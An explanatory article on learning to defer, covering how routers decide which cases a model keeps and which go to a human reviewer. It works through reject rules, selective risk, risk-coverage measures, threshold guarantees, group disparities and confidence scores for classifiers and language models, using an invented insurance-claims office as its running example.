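# Learning to defer: how AI systems decide which cases to hand to a person

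## How decisions are divided between a model and a human reviewer

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that deals with systems in which a model decides some cases alone and a human reviewer decides the rest. A case is any single item that needs a decision, such as an insurance claim, a medical scan, a message that may break a website's rules, or an action that a software agent proposes to take. For example, Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, described content moderation on Facebook and other platforms, where an algorithm filtered out the posts that were easy to recognise as inappropriate and a team of moderators screened the rest.

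The system needs a router, which is a rule or a second model that sends each case to either the model or the human reviewer. Research papers usually call the router a "rejector" and the reviewer an "expert". Deferring or escalating a case means handing it to the reviewer.

### The path of a single case

In a hypothetical insurance office, a model uses each claim's form, photographs and repair bill to estimate the probability that the claim is valid. A simple router compares this estimate with two cut-offs, say 0.1 and 0.9. The office refuses claims below 0.1 and pays those above 0.9 without anyone opening the file. A claim in between, such as one that scores 0.6, goes to a reviewer, who reads it and decides. The reviewer's decision is final, so the model's estimate no longer affects the outcome.

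*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a router of this kind, which applies two thresholds to the output of an existing model. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys research on models that can decline to answer and groups the designs by where the router is placed. The router can filter cases before they reach the model, or it can assess how reliable each of the model's outputs is, as in the claims office. A design can also have no separate router, with "hand this over" as one of the model's possible answers alongside "pay" and "refuse".

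A model may be likely to err on a case because the case is ambiguous, as when an honest claim and a dishonest one have identical paperwork, or because the case is unlike its training data. Hendrickx and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sleep stages and was trained only on recordings of adults. It was right 77.7% of the time on adults and 66.8% on children. A router that looked for unusual recordings withheld the model's output for most of the children. A cut-off on the model's own confidence score could have missed them, because a model can be highly confident on kinds of input that were absent from its training data.

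The reviewer may also have information that the model lacks. A claims reviewer can call the garage, and a doctor can order another test. Madras and colleagues accounted for this from the start, and also for the possibility that the same person may be biased or may judge similar cases differently from one day to the next. Much of the research since then is about reviewers who have extra information but also make mistakes.

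### Rejection, selective prediction and learning to defer

The oldest version of the problem does not model a human reviewer. Chow (1957) treated the machine reading of printed characters as statistical inference and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) set out the best possible rule for rejecting and showed how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other. In this set-up, every rejection carries the same fixed penalty, and the machine should answer only when its expected loss from answering is below that penalty. The penalty is the same whether a clerk then types in the rejected character or the machine scans the page again.

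Assigning a cost to each rejection works if someone can say what that cost is. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) point out in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that often nobody can, because errors and rejections may be measured in different units. For example, it is hard to say how many minutes of a radiologist's time equal one missed tumour. Selective prediction avoids this problem by instead setting a limit on one of two measures of the system's behaviour.

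Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides itself. The rest go to people, and their share is the escalation rate. Selective risk is the model's error rate on the cases it decides. If a model receives 1,000 scans, decides 800 and gets 16 of those wrong, its coverage is 80%, its escalation rate is 20% and its selective risk is 2%. A model can usually lower its selective risk by deciding only the easiest cases, but this also lowers its coverage.

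A hospital that will tolerate an error rate of at most 1% can cap the selective risk at that level and maximize coverage. A hospital with enough radiologists to read 200 scans a day can fix the coverage and minimize selective risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's. The system ranks cases by the expected loss if the model answers, keeps those below a threshold and rejects those above it. (Cases exactly on the threshold may need a random draw.) Only the position of the threshold differs. So a manager who fixes the escalation rate at 20% has also implicitly set the expected loss above which the system rejects a case. The proof assumes the true probabilities are known, though, and a working system has only estimates of them.

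Selective risk leaves out the reviewer's errors. If the radiologists get 20 of their 200 scans wrong, the hospital makes 36 errors in all, but the selective risk of 2% reflects only the model's 16. The usual way of scoring a router also ignores the reviewer's errors. In the table that Hendrickx and colleagues use, a rejection counts as correct whenever the model would have been wrong, even if the person who takes the case makes the same mistake. This could realistically happen, since cases that are hard for the model may be just as hard for the expert, as Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues observe in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*.

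Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, in which a router takes account of the reviewer's errors as well as the model's. The router can therefore learn to keep a case on which the model is unsure. They give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment. A router that accounted only for the model's errors would pass all of these to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, however, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Where the doctor is very good, the model should hand over even cases on which it is fairly confident. The same reasoning applies to fairness. A doctor whose judgements are biased against a group of patients should receive fewer of that group's cases if the model is less biased.

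They also proved that Chow's problem, which has a fixed penalty for rejection, is a special case of their own. The two problems are identical if the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for a reviewer who never errs. Using a fixed penalty therefore means making a strong assumption about the reviewer.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the joint training of a model and a router to work by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri in 2016, and credits Madras and colleagues with later adding human decisions to the training objective. Real records of expert decisions were hard to obtain, so Madras and colleagues simulated three reviewers: one accurate and well informed, one heavily biased, and one whose accuracy varied from group to group. Deferring to these reviewers made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both. Because the reviewers were artificial and their faults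 were known, the results leave open how real people behave when such a system sends them the cases it doesn't decide itself.

### How advice differs from deferral

Most organisations that pair predictive AI with human experts use the model as an adviser instead of deferring. The model recommends a decision on every case, and a person accepts or overrules it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call this the dominant paradigm in *Beyond AI advice*. Mozannar and Sontag describe it as the reverse of their own setting, deferral, in which a router chooses whether to use the person's answer.

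When a model advises, a person makes the final decision on every case. With rejection, selective prediction and learning to defer, the model's answers on the cases it keeps take effect without anyone reviewing them first.

When an AI only advises, a person can answer for the decision in law, which an algorithm cannot do. Berger and colleagues note that the European AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. But someone must look at every case, and Punzi and colleagues observe that people are usually the slowest part of a decision process. The person must also tell good advice from bad, which is difficult. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting faked videos. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgement, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their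 own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. People mostly kept their own answers, which protected them from bad advice but meant they missed much of the benefit of good advice. Good advice was more common, since the AI was right in 77% of cases.

In their alternative, a person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This beat advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It doesn't reduce the workload, though, because every case still needs one human judgement, and 22% to 49% of cases needed a second.

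Routers are also useful when a model only gives advice. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) trained one to choose when to show a person extra information, such as a model's prediction. The best policy shows the information only where it should reduce the person's expected error enough to justify using part of a limited budget. The mathematics is much like that of deferral, with a threshold on an estimated benefit, but the person still makes every decision. In two user studies, the learned policy did better than, or about as well as, letting people choose when to see the information, depending on the task.

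The arrangements can also overlap. An office may show its reviewer the model's estimate on an escalated claim, so the reviewer sees the model's advice in the cases where the model is least reliable. In the basic theory of learning to defer, the reviewer decides without seeing the estimate.

### The loss of the whole system

The aim of learning to defer fits in one sentence: make the total loss as small as possible, counting the model's loss on the cases it keeps, and the reviewer's loss plus the cost of the review on the cases it defers. In the notation of Mozannar and Sontag, slightly simplified, the quantity to minimise is

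L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(h(x), y) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ( ℓ(m, y) + c(x) ) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

x is the information in the case, and y is the right answer. The model h makes the decision h(x), and the reviewer makes the decision m. The router r outputs 0 to leave the case with the model and 1 to hand it to the reviewer. The function ℓ gives the loss from a decision, for example 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The cost of a review, c(x), may vary from case to case. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, so only one half of the expression counts for each case. E is the average over all cases the system will receive.

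Replacing the reviewer's entire part, ℓ(m, y) + c(x), with a constant gives Chow's problem. If that part is kept, handing over a case carries two penalties, one for the reviewer's possible error and one for consulting the reviewer. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, stress that the second penalty applies even when the reviewer is right. Their version of the problem also lets the designer account for a shortage of reviewers by setting a minimum coverage, the share of cases the model must decide itself.

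The designer controls the model h and the router r, but not the reviewer m. The reviewer's habits and knowledge are fixed, and the designer can learn about them only by comparing past decisions with the right answers. Under the formula, the model's mistakes on deferred cases add nothing to the loss, so a model that is good only where the reviewer is weak can work better in the system than one that is more accurate overall. This is why designers train the model and the router together.

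### The claims office in numbers

Suppose the invented office receives 10,000 claims that fall into three groups, and it can tell on arrival which group each claim belongs to. It knows from past records how often the model is right in each group and how often the reviewer is.

| Group | Claims | Model right | Reviewer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 99% | 97% |
| B | 2,500 | 92% | 95% |
| C | 1,500 | 70% | 85% |

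Each review costs the office $5. A wrong decision costs it $50, whether the model or the reviewer makes it, and whether the mistake is paying a bad claim or refusing a good one. In the formula, ℓ is $50 for a wrong decision and $0 for a right one, and c(x) is $5 for every claim.

The model is more accurate than the reviewer on group A and less accurate on B and C. Group C is the hardest for both, a pattern Punzi and colleagues warn about. The reviewer is clearly more accurate than the model there but still gets 15 claims in 100 wrong. Fixed-cost rejection would not use the last column, because it assigns the same cost to handing over any claim. The table also assumes that the reviewer's accuracy stays the same however many claims arrive and whichever groups they come from, which may not hold in a real office.

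## When handing over a case is worth its cost

Chow's rule for rejecting a case compares the expected cost of the model's answer with the cost of a review. Suppose the model is right about a claim with probability p. A mistake costs the claims office $50, so leaving the claim to the model costs (1 − p) × $50 on average. A reviewer who never errs costs $5. The review is cheaper when

(1 − p) × 50 > 5, which is the same as p < 1 − 5/50 = 0.9.

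If an error costs L and a review costs c, the threshold is 1 − c/L, so it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If reviews were free, the threshold would be 100% and the office would escalate any claim with the slightest doubt. If a review cost $25, half the cost of an error, the threshold would be 50%. The likelier of two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so no review would save money.

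The office's simple router already follows this rule. Its cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9 apply to the probability that a claim is valid, and at either cut-off the model's preferred answer has a 90% chance of being right. The cut-offs are symmetrical only because both kinds of mistake cost the same. If paying a bad claim cost $200 and refusing a good one still cost $50, the office should refuse claims below 0.1 as before but pay only those above 0.975.

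Only group C, where the model is right on 70% of claims, falls below the threshold. Reviewing its 1,500 claims costs $7,500. The model's 60 mistakes on A and 200 on B cost another $13,000, for a total of $20,500. Automating everything would cost $35,500, and reviewing everything $50,000. The selective risk is 260 errors in 8,500 claims, or about 3.1%.

The office knows these accuracies from its records, but a system that has only a confidence score for each case must use that score in place of p. A poorly calibrated score puts cases on the wrong side of the threshold. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, recounts a further objection by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that a confidence threshold is generally suboptimal unless the model is the Bayes classifier, which always gives the most probable answer. For example, a crude model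 might assign 80% confidence to two kinds of claim but get one right 95% of the time and the other 65%. No threshold on that score can separate them, but a router trained on the claims themselves might.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

If the reviewer is right with probability q, handing over a claim costs $5 plus (1 − q) × $50. The office should now escalate when

p < q − c/L.

To justify escalation, the reviewer must be more accurate than the model by at least the cost ratio, which here is 10 percentage points. The reviewer is right on 85% of group C, so the threshold for that group is 75%. The model is right on only 70%, so the office still escalates C. The reviewer is also more accurate on group B, by 95% to 92%, but reviewing those 2,500 claims would cost $12,500 and prevent only 75 errors, worth $3,750.

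The reviewer gets 225 of the C claims wrong, which adds $11,250 and brings the total cost to $31,750. Escalation therefore saves $3,750 compared with full automation, rather than the $15,000 calculated for a perfect reviewer.

| Claims reviewed | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost, perfect reviewer | Cost, actual reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.1% | $35,500 | $35,500 |
| C | 85% | 3.1% | $20,500 | $31,750 |
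| B and C | 60% | 1.0% | $23,000 | $40,500 |
| All | 0% | – | $50,000 | $76,500 |

Sending B to the reviewer as well would cut the selective risk to 1%, but the office would lose money.

The two rules escalate the same groups in this example, but they can differ. If the reviewer's accuracy on C were 78%, the threshold would drop to 68% and the model should keep the group, but Chow's rule would still send it to the reviewer, at a loss of $1,500. Handing over C breaks even when the reviewer's accuracy is 80%. That is only five points below the figure in the office's records, and reviewers may do worse than their average on the hard cases a router selects for them.

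Comparing p with q also works case by case. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a proof by Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) that the best router puts a threshold on a score that estimates whether the person is more likely than the model to be right. The hard part is estimating q for a case the reviewer hasn't seen.

### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows what each threshold would achieve, even for an organisation that can't put a price on errors and reviews.

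To draw a risk-coverage curve, an analyst takes cases with known answers, sorts them from the model's most confident to its least, and calculates the error rate among the first one, the first two, and so on to the end. The horizontal axis shows coverage and the vertical axis shows selective risk. In the claims office, the curve stays at 1% until the model has taken all of group A, at 60% coverage. It climbs to 3.1% at 85%, where group B ends, and to 7.1% at full coverage. The manager can see from the steep last stretch that the final 15% of claims account for most of the errors.

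Curves also let an analyst compare confidence scores for the same model. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) tested two scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the network classified only the 60% of photographs with the highest confidence, its error rate on them was 10% if the score was its highest output probability, and more than 20% if the score was based on how much its output varied when they switched off random parts of the network.

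Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret this number as the expected selective risk when every level of coverage is equally likely. For the claims office the area is about 0.019, compared with 0.071 if the model sorted the claims at random. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommended AURC over AUROC, the chance that a right answer receives a higher confidence score than a wrong one. AUROC ignores how many errors a model makes, so it can mislead when comparing models that differ in accuracy.

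The area also depends on the model's accuracy, so a high area can come from poor sorting or from a weak model. Even a perfect sorting, with all 710 of the office's errors at the end, would leave an area of about 0.003. Some researchers subtract this minimum, while *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) reports the area relative to a random ordering. It also gives the coverage a model reaches at a chosen error limit, which is probably more useful for an office that has such a limit. Comparing areas across papers is still risky. According to *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), the value changes with the range of coverage included and with whether the analyst pools several test rounds or averages them.

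In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object that the area under the curve gives far too much weight to confident mistakes. If the model's most confident answer is wrong, the curve starts at 100% and that one error raises every later point. According to a formula in *UtilityBench* (2026), when 20 cases are ranked by confidence, an error in first place adds 4.7 times as much to the area as an error in tenth place.

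Traub and colleagues found a real example on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One method was more accurate than another and sorted its answers better, but had a worse area under its curve. Four of its 446 errors, all made with high confidence, produced the main peaks in that curve. The photographs behind such errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so the method scored worse partly because of mistakes in the data.

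Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the model's accepted errors by all cases instead of by the accepted ones. In the claims office at 85% coverage, this gives 260 in 10,000, or 2.6%. AUGRC averages this share of uncaught errors over every coverage level. An error in first place among 20 counts 1.8 times as much as one in tenth place. When they ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching to AUGRC changed the top three on five. But *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) compared its method with a baseline on both measures and reached the same conclusions with each.

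Neither measure accounts for some errors being more serious than others. *UtilityBench* proves that two systems can have identical AURC even when one system's high-confidence mistakes are serious and the other's are minor. It proposes UtilityAUC, a measure based on utility. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends the area measure to test sets that include unfamiliar kinds of input and lets the router use two scores at once. It takes the best pair of thresholds at each coverage level, so it gives an optimistic estimate of how a router with fixed thresholds would perform. All these measures describe only the model, so the office could improve any of them and still lose money on its reviewer.

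### Choosing a threshold from past cases

A manager who wants a selective risk of at most 5% could read the matching threshold off the curve, but the curve comes from a sample that may, by chance, make the model look better than it is. Geifman and El-Yaniv designed a procedure that accounts for this using held-out cases, which have known answers and played no part in training the model.

Suppose the claims office has 1,000 such claims and will accept a 5% chance that its guarantee is false. The procedure sorts the claims by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. If that threshold is safe, it tries a lower one to gain coverage, and if not, it tries a higher one. It halves the range each time, so it needs at most ten attempts. Any attempt could pass an unsafe threshold by chance, so the procedure divides the 5% equally among the ten, allowing each a 0.5% chance of error.

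At one of these thresholds, say, the model keeps 850 claims and gets 26 wrong, an observed error rate of 3.1%. The procedure then looks for the highest true error rate that is still plausible. This is the rate b at which a sample of 850 would contain 26 errors or fewer only 0.5% of the time:

Σ (from j = 0 to 26) C(850, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)⁸⁵⁰⁻ʲ = 0.005.

Here C(850, j) is the number of ways to choose which j claims are wrong. The solution is about 4.9%, just under the limit, so the threshold passes. A limit of 4% would require a stricter threshold or more data. With ten times as many held-out claims and the same observed error rate, the bound would fall to about 3.6%.

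Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure with a much smaller permitted chance of failure, 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, their network was right on about 93.5% of photographs when it answered them all. With the error rate limited to 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong. On CIFAR-100, a harder task with 100 classes, a network with a 2% limit answered only 21%. In every test they reported, the error rate stayed below the limit.

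The bound is valid however poor the confidence score is, but a poor score may leave the procedure with a threshold whose bound is far from the limit the manager wanted.

Conformal risk control, the method of *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), offers a weaker promise with a simpler calculation. Each held-out case has a loss between 0 and 1, and the method picks the lowest threshold at which

(total loss on the n held-out cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

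where α is the limit. The added 1 treats the next case as if it brought the largest possible loss. For the claims office, let the loss be 1 when the model keeps a claim and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 held-out claims, a limit of 2.7% allows 26 such errors, so the same threshold passes. The 2.7% refers to all incoming claims, including those the office escalates, whereas the 4.9% referred only to the claims the model keeps.

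The guarantee holds only on average, over the possible held-out samples as well as the next case. An office with an unlucky sample may exceed its limit, and the method doesn't estimate how likely that is. The method also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold rises. Selective risk, the error rate among the cases the model keeps, doesn't meet this condition. If the model keeps ten claims with one error, and a stricter threshold removes five of the correct ones, the error rate rises from 10% to 20%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, warns that the original guarantee can then fail arbitrarily badly.

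His correction estimates how much the result depends on any single held-out case and tightens the limit by that amount. In an ImageNet test with 1,000 held-out photographs and a 90% accuracy target, the adjustment was only 0.006, enough to move accuracy from slightly below the target to slightly above it. Learn-then-Test, an older method that limits the chance of failure, like Geifman and El-Yaniv's, was much more cautious. The estimate used in the correction worked in his experiments but doesn't yet have its own proof. One way to check any of these methods directly is to set a range of limits and measure how far the error rate on test data is from each, as *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) does.

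### What the guarantee leaves out

A limit on selective risk applies to the average error rate across the claims the model keeps. The claims office can meet its 5% limit while the model errs on 1% of the A claims it keeps and 8% of the B claims. The limit therefore doesn't guarantee a 5% error rate for a customer in group B whose claim the model refuses. The office could calculate a separate bound for B, but its sample contains only 250 B claims, with 20 errors. Even if it tested a single threshold, the 95% bound for that group would be about 11%. Bounding the error rate for an individual claim is even harder, because the office has only one example of it.

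The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. Suppose that next year the model keeps 3,500 claims from A and 5,000 from B, and is exactly as accurate on each group as before. It would make 435 errors in 8,500 claims, or 5.1%, exceeding the limit because the mix of claims had changed. A new type of fraud could raise the error rate further, since the model's accuracy within a group would also fall. Angelopoulos notes that weighting the held-out cases can extend his approach to some such changes, but he leaves the details to future work.

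### Wider accuracy gaps between groups

Escalating uncertain cases can improve a model's average accuracy on the cases it keeps while making its decisions worse for some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, chosen because a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. In the X-ray data, the model had to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may not have received treatment.

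Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models answered fewer cases, but the group with the lowest accuracy at the start gained much less. On MultiNLI, where a model judges how one sentence relates to another, that group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered half the cases instead of all of them. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where models identified hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the models answered fewer cases. On the other three datasets, the worst group's accuracy both rose and fell.

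The explanation is how the model's confidence is spread across right and wrong answers. Jones and colleagues give every answer a margin, which is the confidence score if the answer is right and the negative of that score if it is wrong. Escalating the uncertain cases removes the answers with margins near zero, leaving the confident right answers at one end and the confident wrong answers at the other.

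In an invented example, two groups of 100 people have margins that form bell curves of the same shape. The model is right on 60 people in one group and 40 in the other. The same threshold removes 37 people from each group. In the stronger group, it removes 20 right answers and 17 wrong ones, leaving 40 right out of 63, or 63%. In the weaker group, it removes 17 right and 20 wrong, leaving 23 right out of 63, or 37%. The accuracy gap grows from 20 points to 27, and the confident mistakes in the weaker group never reach a reviewer.

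Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetrical curves, accuracy rises with the threshold if the model starts at 50% or better and falls if it starts below. A group that starts above 50% can still lose ground relative to the others. To measure this, they compared each system with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across people without regard to group. The real systems performed substantially worse for their worst group than the hypothetical ones did.

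One remedy is to train the model to minimise its loss on whichever group it serves worst. When researchers tested this, the groups started from similar accuracies, and the model's accuracy on the worst-served group rose consistently as it decided fewer cases itself, although small gaps between groups remained on two datasets. The method requires knowing each person's group during training, which many organisations don't record or aren't allowed to use.

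Mao's review of the field lists a later "disparity-free" approach to selective classification by Schreuder and Chzhen (2021). Hendrickx and colleagues cite 2021 work by Lee and colleagues for the more hopeful view that withholding strongly biased predictions can make a model fairer. Angelopoulos corrected a different disparity, in scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. His adjustment brought the average score into line with the actual reoffending rate for three racial groups and both sexes at once. It doesn't close the gap Jones and colleagues measured, which is in error rates among the cases a model keeps.

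Their figures also exclude the escalated cases. A group on which the model performs badly might benefit from having people review more of its cases, if the reviewers are more accurate on that group than the model is.

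## How a model estimates its chance of being right

Unlike the claims office, most systems can't look up the model's accuracy by group, so they must compute a confidence score for each case. A score can be good in two separate ways. It can rank cases well, so that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. It can also be calibrated, so that the model is right on 80% of the cases scored at 80%.

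### Ranking and calibration

The table shows three scores that the office could attach to the same decisions by the same model.

| Score | Group A | Group B | Group C | Claims escalated at a 90% threshold | Model errors among the 1,500 lowest-scored claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 0 | about 107 |
| Inflated | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 0 | 450 |
| Accurate | 99% | 92% | 70% | 1,500 | 450 |

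The constant score is perfectly calibrated, since the model is right on 92.9% of the 10,000 claims. But it can't separate easy claims from hard ones, so an office with time for 1,500 reviews would have to pick claims at random. The inflated score is badly calibrated because it gives 95% to a group where the model is right on only 70%. It still ranks the groups correctly, so all 1,500 reviews go to group C, where the errors are.

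With a fixed review budget, therefore, the scores only need to rank cases well. In the usual method, which Ruggieri and Pugnana describe, an analyst who wants the model to keep 85% of cases sets the threshold at the score that 15% of held-out cases fall below. If the threshold is fixed by costs, like the office's 90%, the scores must be calibrated, at least near 90%. With the inflated score, no claim falls below the threshold, so the office automates everything. The constant score has the same result, although it correctly forecasts 710 errors.

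Labelled cases can help the office choose a threshold that makes up for poor calibration, but no threshold can repair poor ranking. If the office tests its thresholds on held-out claims, it will find that the model is right on only 70% of those scored 95%, and it can raise the threshold to 97%.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The analyst sorts cases into bins by score, finds the difference between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, giving larger bins more weight. For the inflated score this is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.15 × 25, or about 6 percentage points. For the constant score it is zero, even though it is the worst of the three scores at choosing claims for review.

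### Confidence scores for classifiers

A neural network that sorts cases into classes computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(class j) = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T), with T = 1 by default.

The simplest confidence score is the highest probability the model assigns to any possible answer, which needs only the model's ordinary output. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) cites a large comparison from 2023 that found this score hard to beat in practice. Its usual fault is that it is higher than the model's actual chance of being right.

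Temperature scaling corrects this by changing T. A value above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and a value below 1 pushes them apart. An analyst chooses T on held-out cases, so the method needs only one fitted number and a small labelled sample. Its weakness is that it hardly changes how cases rank by confidence. The ranking can change only when there are more than two classes, as an example in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) shows. One image has probabilities of 45%, 40%, 10% and 5%, and another has 40% for one class and 20% for each of the other three. At T = 0.3, the first image's confidence rises to 59% and the second's to 77%, because the second has no close runner-up.

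Rabanser and Papernot tested how much such reordering helps. They trained three networks of different sizes on the CIFAR-100 photographs and compared each with an ideal ranking that puts every right answer above every wrong one. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap to the ideal largely unchanged. Some calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, replaces a range of scores with a single value, so a router that has to choose among the tied cases does so at random.

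An ensemble did best in their tests. It consists of several copies of the network, in this case five, each trained from different random starting settings. Each copy processes the case, and the system averages their probabilities. Suppose a single network gives two claims 90% each. If the five copies give the first claim 90%, 88%, 91%, 89% and 92%, its average stays at 90%. If they give the second 90%, 60%, 95%, 55% and 70%, its average drops to 74%, so the router can now treat the two claims differently. Training and running five copies takes five times as much computation. The copies also learn from the same data, so they may all rely on the same misleading clue, such as the chest tube in the X-rays, and produce the same wrong answer.

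Another option is to train the network to abstain. In one design, the network has an extra output beside the ordinary classes, and training gives partial credit for probability placed there. The network learns to use that output when it can't predict the right class. It still needs only the case as input and takes about as much computation to run as before, but someone must retrain it, which rules the method out for a model bought from a supplier. Hendrickx and colleagues describe this design, which has no separate router, so the office may have to retrain the whole model if the price of a review changes. Rabanser and Papernot tested a related method, self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training. It slightly improved both calibration and ranking.

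In most real tasks, no score could sort cases perfectly. At 85% coverage, a perfect sorting of the claims office's decisions would leave no errors, whereas the accurate score in the table leaves 3.1%. If the claims within each group are indistinguishable on paper, those errors come from the model and the data, and a better score won't remove them. To find out whether a better score is possible, Rabanser and Papernot suggest training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model identifies them more reliably than the first model's confidence does, the ranking can be improved.

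### Confidence scores for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as answers get longer, so many systems use an average instead. Both measure how likely the wording is, which may have little to do with whether the answer is true. Both also require token probabilities, which some suppliers don't provide. Of the 27 confidence methods that *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compared, 16 needed token probabilities or other internal data, and 11 used only the written answers.

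A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token for "true". This requires one extra call to the model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested it on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a small reasoning model, using ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The calibration error was 58 points for the summed token score, 38 for the average, and 32 to 34 for the true-or-false question, depending on the prompt. Even the best of these three scores would be of little use with a cost-based threshold.

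#### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. A typical prompt, reproduced in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), contains the question, the model's response and a request for a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the number often barely varies. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found that GPT-5-nano gave nearly constant confidence, so a router can only keep every case or escalate every case.

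A model's stated confidence also depends on how someone asks for it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions and mathematics. They asked for confidence as a number, as one of five labels such as "mostly guessing", and as a choice between answering and passing. The three versions barely correlated, with coefficients between −0.07 and 0.25. In the answer-or-pass version, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had reported a confidence of 90 or more.

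#### Agreement among repeated answers

A system can also put the same question to the model many times, with some randomness in the output, and use the share of answers that agree as its estimate. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to reply only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong, and the disagreement would have shown that it was guessing. Generating more answers takes more compute, and the method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

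In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether a model is more likely to be right when it gives the same answer repeatedly. The data were 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Agreement predicted correctness in every comparison, but weakly. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA results, and its majority answer was right in 52% of those, compared with 48% of all its GPQA results. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini agreed with itself less often, but its agreement was a better predictor. Its accuracy was 64% when agreement was strong, compared with 52% overall.

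The people who collected the data wrote their own prompts and didn't log the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions. The larger model again agreed with itself more without being more accurate. An exploratory check on three Claude models from Anthropic, up to Opus 4.7, showed similar overconfidence in the largest. GPT and the two smaller Claude models also chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain, which makes asking a second company's model a weaker safeguard than it looks.

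#### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers passed between its layers. Running one takes very little compute, but training one requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals. Probes can find information that the written answer omits. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites results in which probes had an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance (0.5).

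Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree, using the model's activations at the end of the question, before it had written anything. For factual questions, the probes often worked from the first or second layer on. But in 9 of 11 such tests, a simple classifier that used only the words of the question did as well as the probe at that early layer. The probe may have learned which questions look hard from their wording, in which case it could fail on questions worded differently.

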